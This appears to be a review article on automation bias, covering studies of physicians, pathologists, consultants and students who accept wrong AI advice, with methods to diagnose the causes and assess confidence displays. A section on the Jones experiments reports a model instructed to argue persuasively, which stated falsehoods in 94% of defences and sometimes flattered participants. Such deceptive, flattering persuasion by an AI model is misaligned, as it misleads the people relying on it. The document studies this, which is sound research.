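These averages show only net gains. Among the 25 physicians who saw the white man, the improvement was about 18 extra correct answers. That could mean 18 useful switches and no harmful ones, or 25 useful and 7 harmful. The researchers randomised which actor the physicians saw, but not whether they got advice, so part of the gain could have come from thinking about each question twice.

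The trial had little chance of detecting harmful switches. On the opening question, whether to send the patient to the emergency department, only 6 of the 50 physicians (12%) were right at first, so at most 6 could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's prepared response also recommended the right option. A trial with mostly correct advice can show that people accept good advice, but not whether they would reject bad advice, because they receive so little of it.

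This problem could have arisen in the study by Goh and colleagues. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. Before seeing any advice, 62% of the physicians had given the same wrong answer. If they had received this version, the advice would have matched the mistake most of them had already made, and a count of harmful switches would have missed the problem.

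*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* covers about 1,030 decisions on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. After correct advice, examiners changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 8.3% of decisions. More often, in 16% of cases, they disregarded correct advice and ended up wrong.

Some examiners in the study also changed their answers in ways the advice can't explain. Some started with the right diagnosis, saw that the AI agreed, and still switched to a wrong one. In five decisions, examiners moved from a wrong answer to a right one although the AI was wrong. The researchers would have needed a group that answered twice without advice to tell how many of the harmful switches the AI caused.

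### Errors planted in language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that tested how 44 physicians respond to bad advice from a language model. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

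Raters who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The share of cases with a correct leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%, or by 18.3 points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the fall on the flawed cases was about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

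The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), dates from about three weeks before the trial began, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose their analysis after seeing the results. But the trial compares flawed advice with error-free advice, so it can't show whether physicians with no AI would have scored higher than the group with flawed advice. They too would probably have scored below the group with error-free advice. The trial is therefore good evidence that wrong advice gives worse results than right advice, but weaker evidence for the paper's stronger claim that the errors degraded the physicians' own performance.

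The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction, some of it in judging AI output, was not enough to protect these physicians from incorrect advice. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

A follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in the same proportion as in the earlier study. Both groups received the errors, but only one saw accuracy ratings. The trial therefore tests whether the ratings help and does not measure how much harm the errors did.

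*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below a baseline, apparently measured without AI. It also reports that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. This almost certainly refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. If half of the decisions had been right without AI, a tenfold increase in the odds would mean about 91% were right with correct recommendations.

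All of these experiments used invented or past cases, so no patient suffered from a mistake. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites an older study of real patients whose electrocardiograms a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of all cases this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. More than half of the accepted errors therefore did not lead to such treatment.

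### Pathologists under time pressure

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample belong to a tumour. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts make these estimates online, with and without AI advice and time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but they also abandoned correct initial estimates because of incorrect AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make them worse, because the pathologists relied more on the wrong advice.

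When the answer is a number, the size of errors matters as well as how often they occur. Suppose a pathologist is estimating a percentage whose true value is 25%. She first says 20%, the AI wrongly says 60%, and she settles on 34%. Her error has grown from 5 points to 9. If the researchers count any estimate within 10 points as correct, she was right both times, and the harm does not appear in the count. Studies of numerical advice should therefore also report the size of the errors.

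The pathologist in this example shows anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen. The later study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that time pressure strengthened this effect. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, though they may also have underused its good advice.

Difficult cases seem to have a similar effect to a lack of time. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, pathologists, including some who specialised in this kind of diagnosis, classified liver cancers with and without help from a real model. On the easier cases, their accuracy was 91.7% without help and 65.4% when the model was wrong, a drop of about 26 points. On the hardest cases, it dropped about 45 points, from 76% without help to 31% when the model was wrong.

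Those drops are probably too large, because unaided accuracy was measured on every case of a given difficulty and assisted accuracy only on the slides that the model got wrong. Those slides may well be harder for people too, so the pathologists might have done worse than usual on them even without help. Studies can avoid this problem by planting errors in randomly chosen cases.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* gives a better idea of how many errors a fairly reliable model can cause. Pathologists carried out 920 AI-assisted reviews, 312 of them on slides with cancer, and missed the cancer 35 times. The model was also wrong in 19 of those misses. In 5 of those 19, the pathologist had correctly diagnosed the same slide without AI, so these are the errors the model most likely caused. They make up 1.6% of the reviews of cancer slides. In the other 16 misses,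 the model was right. Warning pathologists against trusting this model might have prevented a few of the 5 errors, but it might also have led them to miss more cancers that the model had detected.

### Consultants and peer reviewers

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment outside medicine. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had designed the problem to be beyond GPT-4. The spreadsheet was misleading unless the reader noticed certain details in the interviews.

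About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and about 60% of those who also received a short training session on using it. As in the Pakistani trial, some training in AI did not guarantee protection against incorrect advice, but this study also had an untrained group for comparison. The training may even have done harm, perhaps by encouraging the consultants to use GPT-4 more.

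The consultants gave no answer before seeing GPT-4's output, so the experiment doesn't measure harmful switches. Many were probably building on an analysis GPT-4 had written, which makes the task closer to judging AI-written text than to revising a draft. Graders also rated write-ups more highly when the consultants had used AI, even though more of the recommendations were wrong. A manager who read only the finished reports could easily have concluded that the AI was helping.

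Peer reviewers at a scientific conference are much more like essay writers, because each has already written a review when the feedback arrives. In Thakkar and colleagues' trial at the ICLR 2025 conference, an AI system commented on reviews that were vague, unprofessional in tone or based on a misreading of the paper. To try to stop wrong feedback from reaching reviewers, the researchers had some language models draft comments and others combine and criticise them, then ran a set of automatic tests on the result. If the feedback failed, the reviewer received none.

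People who compared the reviews without knowing which had been revised found the revised ones more informative. The filter may have contributed to this, but the trial cannot show how much, because no group received unfiltered comments. The trial also didn't measure how often reviewers accepted invalid feedback, since the researchers were trying to help reviewers and had good reason not to plant errors in a real conference. The trial supports using carefully filtered feedback, but it doesn't show that reviewers would have rejected the comments the filter removed.

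### How expertise changes susceptibility

The table compares the studies that report accuracy or harmful switches. A dash means that the study offers no comparable figure.

| Task | Wrong advice | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with wrong advice | Effect of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram categories | 12 of 40 cases | Not measured (80–82% with correct advice) | 20%, 25% and 46%, from least to most experienced | Less harm |
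| Cancers the AI missed on mammograms | More misses than in practice | 71% | 39% | – |
| Brain aneurysms | False findings in 10 of 20 cases | 63%, 60% and 63%, from least to most experienced | 23%, 47% and 63% | No measurable harm to the most experienced |
| Liver cancer, easier cases | The model's own errors | 92% | 65% | – |
| Liver cancer, hardest cases | The model's own errors | 76% | 31% | Specialists also misled |
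| Tumour-cell estimates | – | – | 7% harmful switches | Less reliance, in a later study |
| Six written diagnostic cases | 3 of 6 cases | Not measured (85% with correct advice) | 73% across all six cases | – |
| Chest pain | None planted | 47% and 63% | Not measured (65% and 80% after advice) | – |
| Consulting problem | Chosen to defeat GPT-4 | 84% | 60–70% | – |

These professions can't be ranked by the size of the drop, because the tasks, error rates and scoring differ. Within studies, though, people with more expertise usually resisted wrong advice better. The clearest example is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On 10 of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced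 readers rated these scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually skeptical or trusting reader could have changed these results.

Experts might resist wrong advice because they are better at judging it, or because they are less inclined to take any advice. Dratsch's results favour the first explanation. The most experienced radiologists matched correct suggestions at least as often as the least experienced did (82.3% against 79.7%), and were much more accurate when the suggestion was wrong. If they had only been less inclined to take advice, they would probably have rejected more of the correct suggestions too, unless their own knowledge led them to the same answers.

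In the Barrett's study, by contrast, experts seem to have benefited less from good advice. Non-experts were significantly more likely than experts to correct a wrong diagnosis after the AI made a correct suggestion. Experts were more likely to give up a correct diagnosis even when the AI agreed with it. Experts may have benefited less partly because they have fewer mistakes to correct, but an expert who resists advice in general will miss some useful corrections.

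Expertise helps most when it includes the fact that exposes the error. Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and orderly, but it recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, which a randomised trial had found increases deaths. When they asked GPT-4 to check the plan, it approved the plan and then cited international guidelines that advise against starting so early. It changed its answer only after they brought up the trial. An infectious-disease specialist would probably know about that trial, but even an experienced surgeon might not.

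Even when specialist knowledge doesn't prevent a mistake, it can make the mistake less serious. In the study with 920 assisted reviews, a head-and-neck specialist who missed a cancer accepted the AI's diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia, a severely abnormal growth that is not yet an invasive cancer. Another specialist rejected a diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade instead. Both were wrong, but high-grade dysplasia was much closer to the truth than a report of only mildly abnormal tissue.

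Incorrect advice can also mislead experts when they believe it comes from a human. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so a hospital may need to look at how its doctors take advice in general, not only at their attitude to AI.

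Professionals may also lose expertise if they use AI routinely. The same review reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who sometimes worked with AI and sometimes without it. Before AI came into regular use at their centres, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of those performed without AI. The study measured how well they worked unaided, not whether they accepted wrong advice. It also only compared two periods, so a change in patients or season could explain part of the fall. But if the decline is real, experts who catch an AI's mistakes today may no longer catch them after years of working with it.

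## Finding out why incorrect feedback was accepted

A student who accepts a false comment about her loop may have clicked "accept all" without reading it. She may have read it without knowing how `range` works, or she may have decided that a usually reliable tool was probably right. The broken program looks the same in every case, but a lesson on `range` will help her only if she didn't know how it works.

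Anyone who finds that revisers accept too many invalid suggestions should look for the cause before choosing a remedy. The likely causes are automation bias, too little knowledge to judge the suggestions, checks that seem not to be worth the effort, reasonable deference to a source that is usually right, persuasive wording, and an interface that makes accepting everything the easiest option. Each should produce a somewhat different pattern in the data, though several can operate at once.

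### Automation bias, from cockpits to drafts

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, partly through studies of pilots. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would not shut down an engine because of such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

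In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work alongside research on complacency, or monitoring a machine too little. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for an operator's attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias depends on attention too. A pilot who follows a false alert may not look at the other instruments, may look without taking in what they show, or may notice the contradiction and discount it. Similarly, a student may not look back at her loop, may reread it without working out what it does, or may see that it returns 15 and assume that the AI knows better.

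Goddard and colleagues identified workload, task complexity and time pressure as conditions that make automation bias more likely. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that it also occurs when people have only one task, typically a diagnosis, and the advice is hard to verify. Revising a draft is much more like that than like flying a plane. They linked the bias to mental load, but few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a control condition. In the prescribing experiment with medical students, neither interruptions nor more complex cases made a difference, so a lighter workload may not solve the problem.

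The term "automation bias" doesn't always imply a cause. Gadala (2017), in a doctoral thesis also called *Automation bias*, uses it for decision errors that people make with a tool but would not make without it, and acknowledges that many researchers use it more narrowly. Any of the six causes could produce automation bias in this broad sense. For diagnosis, the narrower sense of too little independent checking is more useful. It applies only if the reviser could have recognised the mistake.

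Automation bias in this narrower sense should show up as missing checks in a record of the person's work. In research on electronic prescribing, fewer people opened the relevant drug references when the software gave wrong advice than when they worked without software. People who spent a smaller share of their time on the references also made more errors.

A second look can show whether revisers had the knowledge to do better. Suppose the teacher whose class accepted 80% of the valid suggestions and 60% of the invalid ones (d′ = 0.59) then shows the students the same suggestions one at a time, each beside the passage it concerns, and asks whether the criticism is true and the change would help. There are three results worth distinguishing:

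- They endorse 80% of the valid suggestions and 35% of the invalid ones. Their d′ has roughly doubled, to 1.23, so they could have caught many of the mistakes the first time.
- They endorse 80% and 60% again. They probably lack the knowledge to judge.
- They endorse 60% and 37%. Their d′ is still 0.59, so the question has only made them more cautious.

Students may skim a teacher's comments just as carelessly, so even the first result doesn't prove that they accepted the incorrect feedback because it came from an AI. To test whether the source matters, the teacher can give everyone identical comments and tell half the class that they came from an AI and the other half that they came from a person.

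### Whether the AI label makes people defer

*Fallible feedback* reports an experiment in which 477 participants judged the accuracy of comments on writing samples. The researchers chose accurate, inaccurate and ambiguous comments and presented them as coming from either human tutors in training or an AI tutor under development. Participants were more likely to judge identical feedback inaccurate when they believed it came from the AI, and they were more confident in those judgements.

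If people accepted wrong feedback because they thought machines had better judgement than humans, the AI label should have had the opposite effect. But general distrust of AI feedback only makes people less willing to accept it, whether it's right or wrong, so the result doesn't show that they are good at spotting an AI's mistakes. The participants also only judged the comments, whereas someone revising their own work may follow a comment they think is wrong, as some of the eighth-graders may have done to satisfy PyrEval.

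The physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Together, the two experiments give little reason to assume that people accept wrong feedback because of the AI label. If the label makes no difference in a team's own test, the team should look for another cause.

### When following the adviser is the best policy

People can accept wrong suggestions because they are following a sensible policy, not only because of the faulty reasoning that the word "bias" suggests. Suppose 90% of a tool's suggestions are valid, a student can't tell which, and a valid change again adds one point to her essay while an invalid one subtracts three. If she accepts everything, she gains an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points per suggestion. If she rejects everything, she gains nothing. Accepting everything is therefore her best option, even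 though it means accepting every invalid suggestion.

Holm and colleagues make a similar argument about the junior doctor in the emergency department. Her hospital has told her to use the AI and to have confidence in it, and she has little time. Overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague who gave advice over the phone. They also expect hospitals to introduce such systems once the systems make fewer errors than clinicians, even if they still make some. A hospital that does this has accepted that its doctors will sometimes follow wrong advice.

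One reply is that even when advice is accurate on average, the reviser may have reason to doubt it in a particular case. Holm and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where treatment improved their survival. A doctor who knows this should not defer to the algorithm about a patient with asthma, however accurate it is on average. Similarly, a student who can check a comment against her own report should not defer to it just because the feedback is usually accurate. Holm and colleagues accept this limit on deference and say that a professional who acted on obviously flawed advice could be negligent.

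The argument also leaves out the option of checking. Let v be the share of suggestions that are valid, h the harm from accepting an invalid one, k the cost of a check in the same units, and q the share of invalid suggestions that the check would expose. If accepting unchecked is better than rejecting unchecked, and the check never leads the reviser to reject a valid suggestion, then checking pays when

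k < q(1 − v)h

For the student whose tool is right 90% of the time, a perfect check is worth up to 0.3 points. If the tool improves to 98%, that falls to 0.06 points. With the original tool, a check is also worth just 0.06 points if she knows so little that she would catch only one invalid suggestion in five.

Deference, missing knowledge and the effort of checking are therefore parts of the same decision, and skipping a check can be reasonable. Revisers show bias when a check is clearly worth the effort and they still don't make it. Not every accepted error fits that description, so a count of such errors cannot by itself show that revisers are biased.

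If people defer to feedback reasonably, they should accept more of it from a reliable source than from an unreliable one. Bai and Hu's students did this with Pigai, accepting more of the kinds of suggestion that it got right more often. To test for this, a researcher can let two groups use tools of different reliability for a while, then give both groups the same suggestions. If the groups accept them equally often, they are not basing their trust on the tool's record.

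### Whether people learn how reliable an adviser is

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with this design. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and participants in the first two experiments got 49% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

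On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the right answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback on answers | Model always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
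|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Confident, correct for about half | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people were more likely to follow a model that had been right than one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

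In Experiment 3, every participant began the fifth question with a right answer and the model argued for the wrong one. Every switch was therefore harmful, though the figures are easy to misread as showing healthy trust in a helpful model. Feedback seems to have protected people from a model that was always wrong, but left them more exposed to the first mistake of a model that had always been right, because it was reasonable to defer to that model.

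Trust began high and changed mostly when people saw evidence of errors. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5, participants adopted the model's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, before it had any track record. Some people noticed mistakes even without feedback. In Experiment 2, they estimated that the always-wrong model made more incorrect statements than the always-right one, but they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

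High initial trust may have been reasonable, because participants were doing no better than guessing and a language model not instructed to mislead them would probably do better. Accepting the model's answer after four consecutive errors is harder to defend. An adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions is as useful as one that is always right, since people can choose the other answer. Yet 61% of participants in Experiment 1 accepted the always-wrong model's fifth answer. That is less striking given how unsure they were of their own answers, but it was still significantly higher than the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues would have expected to switch by chance.

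Most people who revise work are in a similar position to the participants without feedback. A student who accepts 15 suggestions gets one grade for the essay, perhaps a week later, and can't tell from it which changes helped. A doctor may never find out whether she was right to change a diagnosis. Programmers with good tests do learn quickly, but only about faults that the tests detect. A reviser may therefore use a tool for years and learn very little about how often it is wrong. A teacher could help by telling students which of their past changes were right. But if the tool has a good record, this may also make students more likely to accept its next mistake.

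These rates should not be applied directly to a critic model, because Jones and colleagues instructed their model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. When it had to defend a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations and gave up its position in only 8%. An ordinary critic isn't instructed to defend its errors, so it may back down more readily when a reviser objects. But an honest mistake could also be more convincing than an assigned one. One assigned answer, about how fast a sourdough starter grows, was so hard to defend that the model gave it up in 54% of conversations.

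The participants also had only five short conversations, all in one session, and earned nothing for accuracy. People might learn more about an adviser over months, or take more care when a mistake matters.

### Persuasive wording

Fluent, confident wording may persuade a reviser to accept criticism they would have rejected in plainer words. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that a generative model's assured language can convey more confidence than its output deserves, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

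Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues offers some evidence that the model's argument made people more likely to accept incorrect feedback. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a message claiming to give the correct answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who discussed it with the model.

But argument also helped people tell right advice from wrong. On the first four questions, when the model disagreed with participants who received no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones after a conversation, compared with 25% and 32% after the bare message. Their ability to tell true answers from false ones, measured by d′, was about 0.9 with conversation and −0.2 without it. The conversations made people much more willing to switch, but also gave them arguments to evaluate.

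This benefit depended on how confident people were initially. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth made the model only about 1 percentage point more persuasive if participants began 50% confident, but 17 points more persuasive if they began 90% confident. A well-argued false comment is therefore likely to be most dangerous where the writer has no firm view.

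Human advisers in Experiment 4 were less persuasive than GPT-5. Including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A perfect record made the model more persuasive but had no clear effect for humans. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", although 94% of those who talked to the model recognised it as an AI. The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The model's advantage may therefore have come from what it wrote, which would also explain why the result differs from *Fallible feedback*, where the comments were identical and the AI label made people more sceptical.

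Flattery may matter too. When the model's first message flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds that she would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive. A team can't rule out persuasive wording just because its tool doesn't flatter.

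To test whether polished wording leads revisers to accept incorrect feedback, a researcher can write a plain and a polished version of each suggestion, with the same criticism, reasons and proposed change. Each reviser should receive one version at random. If revisers accept more invalid suggestions when the wording is polished, the wording is part of the problem. The test should also include valid suggestions, because polish could make all feedback easier to understand.

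### Missing knowledge and costly checks

A reviser who lacks knowledge may check a comment carefully against her draft and still be unable to tell whether the comment is right. Her mistakes should cluster in the topics she knows least about, and more time should help little. This explanation fits the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study, who followed wrong suggestions most often.

The most direct test is to ask about the relevant fact without any AI feedback. Before the code review, the teacher can ask which numbers `range(1, 6)` produces. A student who correctly answers 1 to 5 and later accepts the false off-by-one comment knew this but didn't apply it. The question should come first because a false comment may change what the student believes. The teacher should also mix it with other questions so that it doesn't alert students to the error.

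Asking people how much they know is a poor way to find out why they accepted incorrect feedback. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated their expertise higher answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the model. People who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted it slightly better. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so these results are weak evidence about real experts. Confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

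Other revisers know how to check a suggestion but don't think it is worth the effort. They are likely to accept more invalid suggestions when a check takes longer, such as looking up a reference, and fewer when it takes a few seconds. They are also likely to accept more near a deadline and fewer when a mistake would have serious consequences. Time pressure and high stakes can affect attention as well, so neither of these last two patterns proves that revisers skipped the check because of the effort.

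A better test is to make the check cheaper and leave everything else alone. For a program, the teacher could add a button that runs the old and new versions on the same input and shows both results beside the correct one. What students do with the button helps to separate three causes:

- If they use it and reject the false comments, the cost of checking was the obstacle.
- If they ignore it, automation bias becomes more likely.
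- If they use it but misinterpret the results, they lack knowledge.

In the prescribing experiment, the drug reference was one click away, so the effort of finding it can't have been the main obstacle. But reading it still took time, and the students may have thought the software made reading it unnecessary.

### An easy "accept all"

If accepting eight suggestions takes one click and rejecting two of them takes several more, some revisers will accept all eight despite doubting a few, and others will accept them without reading them. Either way, acceptance rates for both valid and invalid suggestions will be close to 100%, and many revisers will make the same choice on every suggestion, like the students in Tao's experiment who accepted everything.

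Decision times help show whether students read the feedback. Eight comments of 40 words each take about 80 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A student who accepts them all after 15 seconds has not read them properly. One who accepts them all after five minutes may have been persuaded or may have judged the tool reliable enough.

To test whether the interface is responsible, a team can randomly give half of its revisers a version in which accepting and rejecting take the same number of clicks, with no "accept all" button. The suggestions should keep the same wording, order and position on the screen, which Goddard and colleagues list among the design features that can affect automation bias. If acceptance of invalid suggestions falls sharply in the new version, the old interface was part of the cause. Comparing d′ between the versions shows whether revisers also got better at telling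 valid suggestions from invalid ones.

### Matching causes to the data

A team can start with its existing logs, which may already show that people accept suggestions too quickly to have read them. Next, it can ask people to take a second look and give them a short knowledge test, since neither requires changing the tool. After that, the team should change one thing at a time. If it removes the "accept all" button and rewrites the comments in the same week, it won't know which change had an effect.

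Revisers' explanations are useful but need checking against their behaviour. Tao and colleagues collected students' written reasons for accepting flawed suggestions. These reasons can reveal misunderstandings that a log would miss. But people don't always know how they respond to advice. The pilots who shut down an engine insisted that they would never do so. Participants in Jones's first experiment followed the always-wrong model 61% of the time on the fifth question, then rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average.

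| Cause | Sign in the data | Test that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Revisers make few checks, even easy ones, but recognise the mistakes when they look again | Give a second look; attribute identical comments to an AI or a person |
| Missing knowledge | Errors cluster by topic, and d′ stays low however long revisers take | Ask about the relevant fact before they see the feedback |
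| Costly checks | Invalid acceptance is highest where checking takes longest | Make the check quicker and see whether revisers use it |
| Reasonable deference | Acceptance rises and falls with the source's record | Vary the record, then give everyone the same suggestions |
| Persuasive wording | Acceptance changes with the wording when the content is the same | Randomly assign plain and polished versions |
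| Easy "accept all" | Valid and invalid acceptance are both near 100%, often after too little time to read | Make accepting and rejecting equally easy |

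## Showing revisers the AI's confidence, reasons and sources

A junior doctor who sensibly follows a reliable AI system would do even better if she knew which of its answers to doubt. Developers have tried to help by showing the model's confidence in each answer, the reasons for it, or the sources that support it. Confidence displays often change how much people trust an answer without making their final answers more accurate. Showing sources has worked better, at least when the sources are real.

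### What a confidence display needs

Showing an AI's confidence can improve a reviser's decisions only if that confidence is higher when the AI is more likely to be right, and she interprets it correctly. To do better than following the number, she must also know something the AI doesn't.

A tool's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, about 80% of the suggestions it marks as 80% certain should be valid. But a perfectly calibrated tool can still be no help. Suppose four tools each make ten suggestions on an essay, and seven of each tool's ten are valid. As before, a valid change adds one point and an invalid one subtracts three, so accepting a suggestion unchecked raises the expected score only if the suggestion is more than 75% likely to be valid.

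| Tool | Stated confidence | Valid suggestions | Calibrated? | Result of following the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on all ten | 7 of 10 | No | −2 (accept all) |
| B | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | Yes | 0 (reject all) |
| C | 80% on five, 60% on five | 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 | Yes | +1 |
| D | 100% on five, 40% on five | 5 of 5 and 2 of 5 | Yes | +5 |

Tools B, C and D are all calibrated, but D is far more useful because its confidence better separates valid suggestions from invalid ones. Researchers often measure this separation with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid suggestion has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen invalid one, counting ties as half. Tool B scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while C scores about 0.62 and D about 0.86.

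### When confidence doesn't track accuracy

Researchers get confidence figures from a model in several ways. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) used the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) asked the model how confident it was, then adjusted its figures using questions with known answers.

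How well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones varies a lot by task. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Most models therefore fall between tools C and D. But on Xu and colleagues' mixture of science questions, long documents and deception puzzles, GPT-5-mini's confidence had a similar distribution for right and wrong answers. When they used that confidence to choose between the model's answer and a human's, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect choices would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

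A team therefore shouldn't assume that a confidence figure that is reliable for trivia will be reliable for comments on essays. It can check by having experts judge 50 of its tool's suggestions with 80% confidence. If the figure is accurate, about 40 should be valid, although chance could easily produce 35 to 45. The team should then repeat the check with low-confidence suggestions.

### When people misread it

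People interpret confidence figures differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight participants. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

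Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw no indicator, while others saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a verbal cue. Participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62, a tiny difference given that the percentages shown were 85% and 30%. They were no better at judging the content itself, rating right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose, so the experiment may understate how much attention a reviser would pay. Still, the eighth-graders who acted on nearly every false criticism were making revisions, and they had a confidence column in front of them.

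When participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell slightly more on average if the answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that displays should perhaps err on the side of low confidence. This could make sense where an invalid change does a lot of harm, but understated confidence is also miscalibrated and will lead revisers to reject valid suggestions.

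Showing people an AI's confidence can also make them more confident in their own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answers were about 78% confident and were right 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's confidence were right about as often (70%), but were 85% confident.

### Hedged wording and highlighted passages

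A tool can express doubt in words instead, but small differences in wording matter more than a developer might expect. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Share relying on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
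| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

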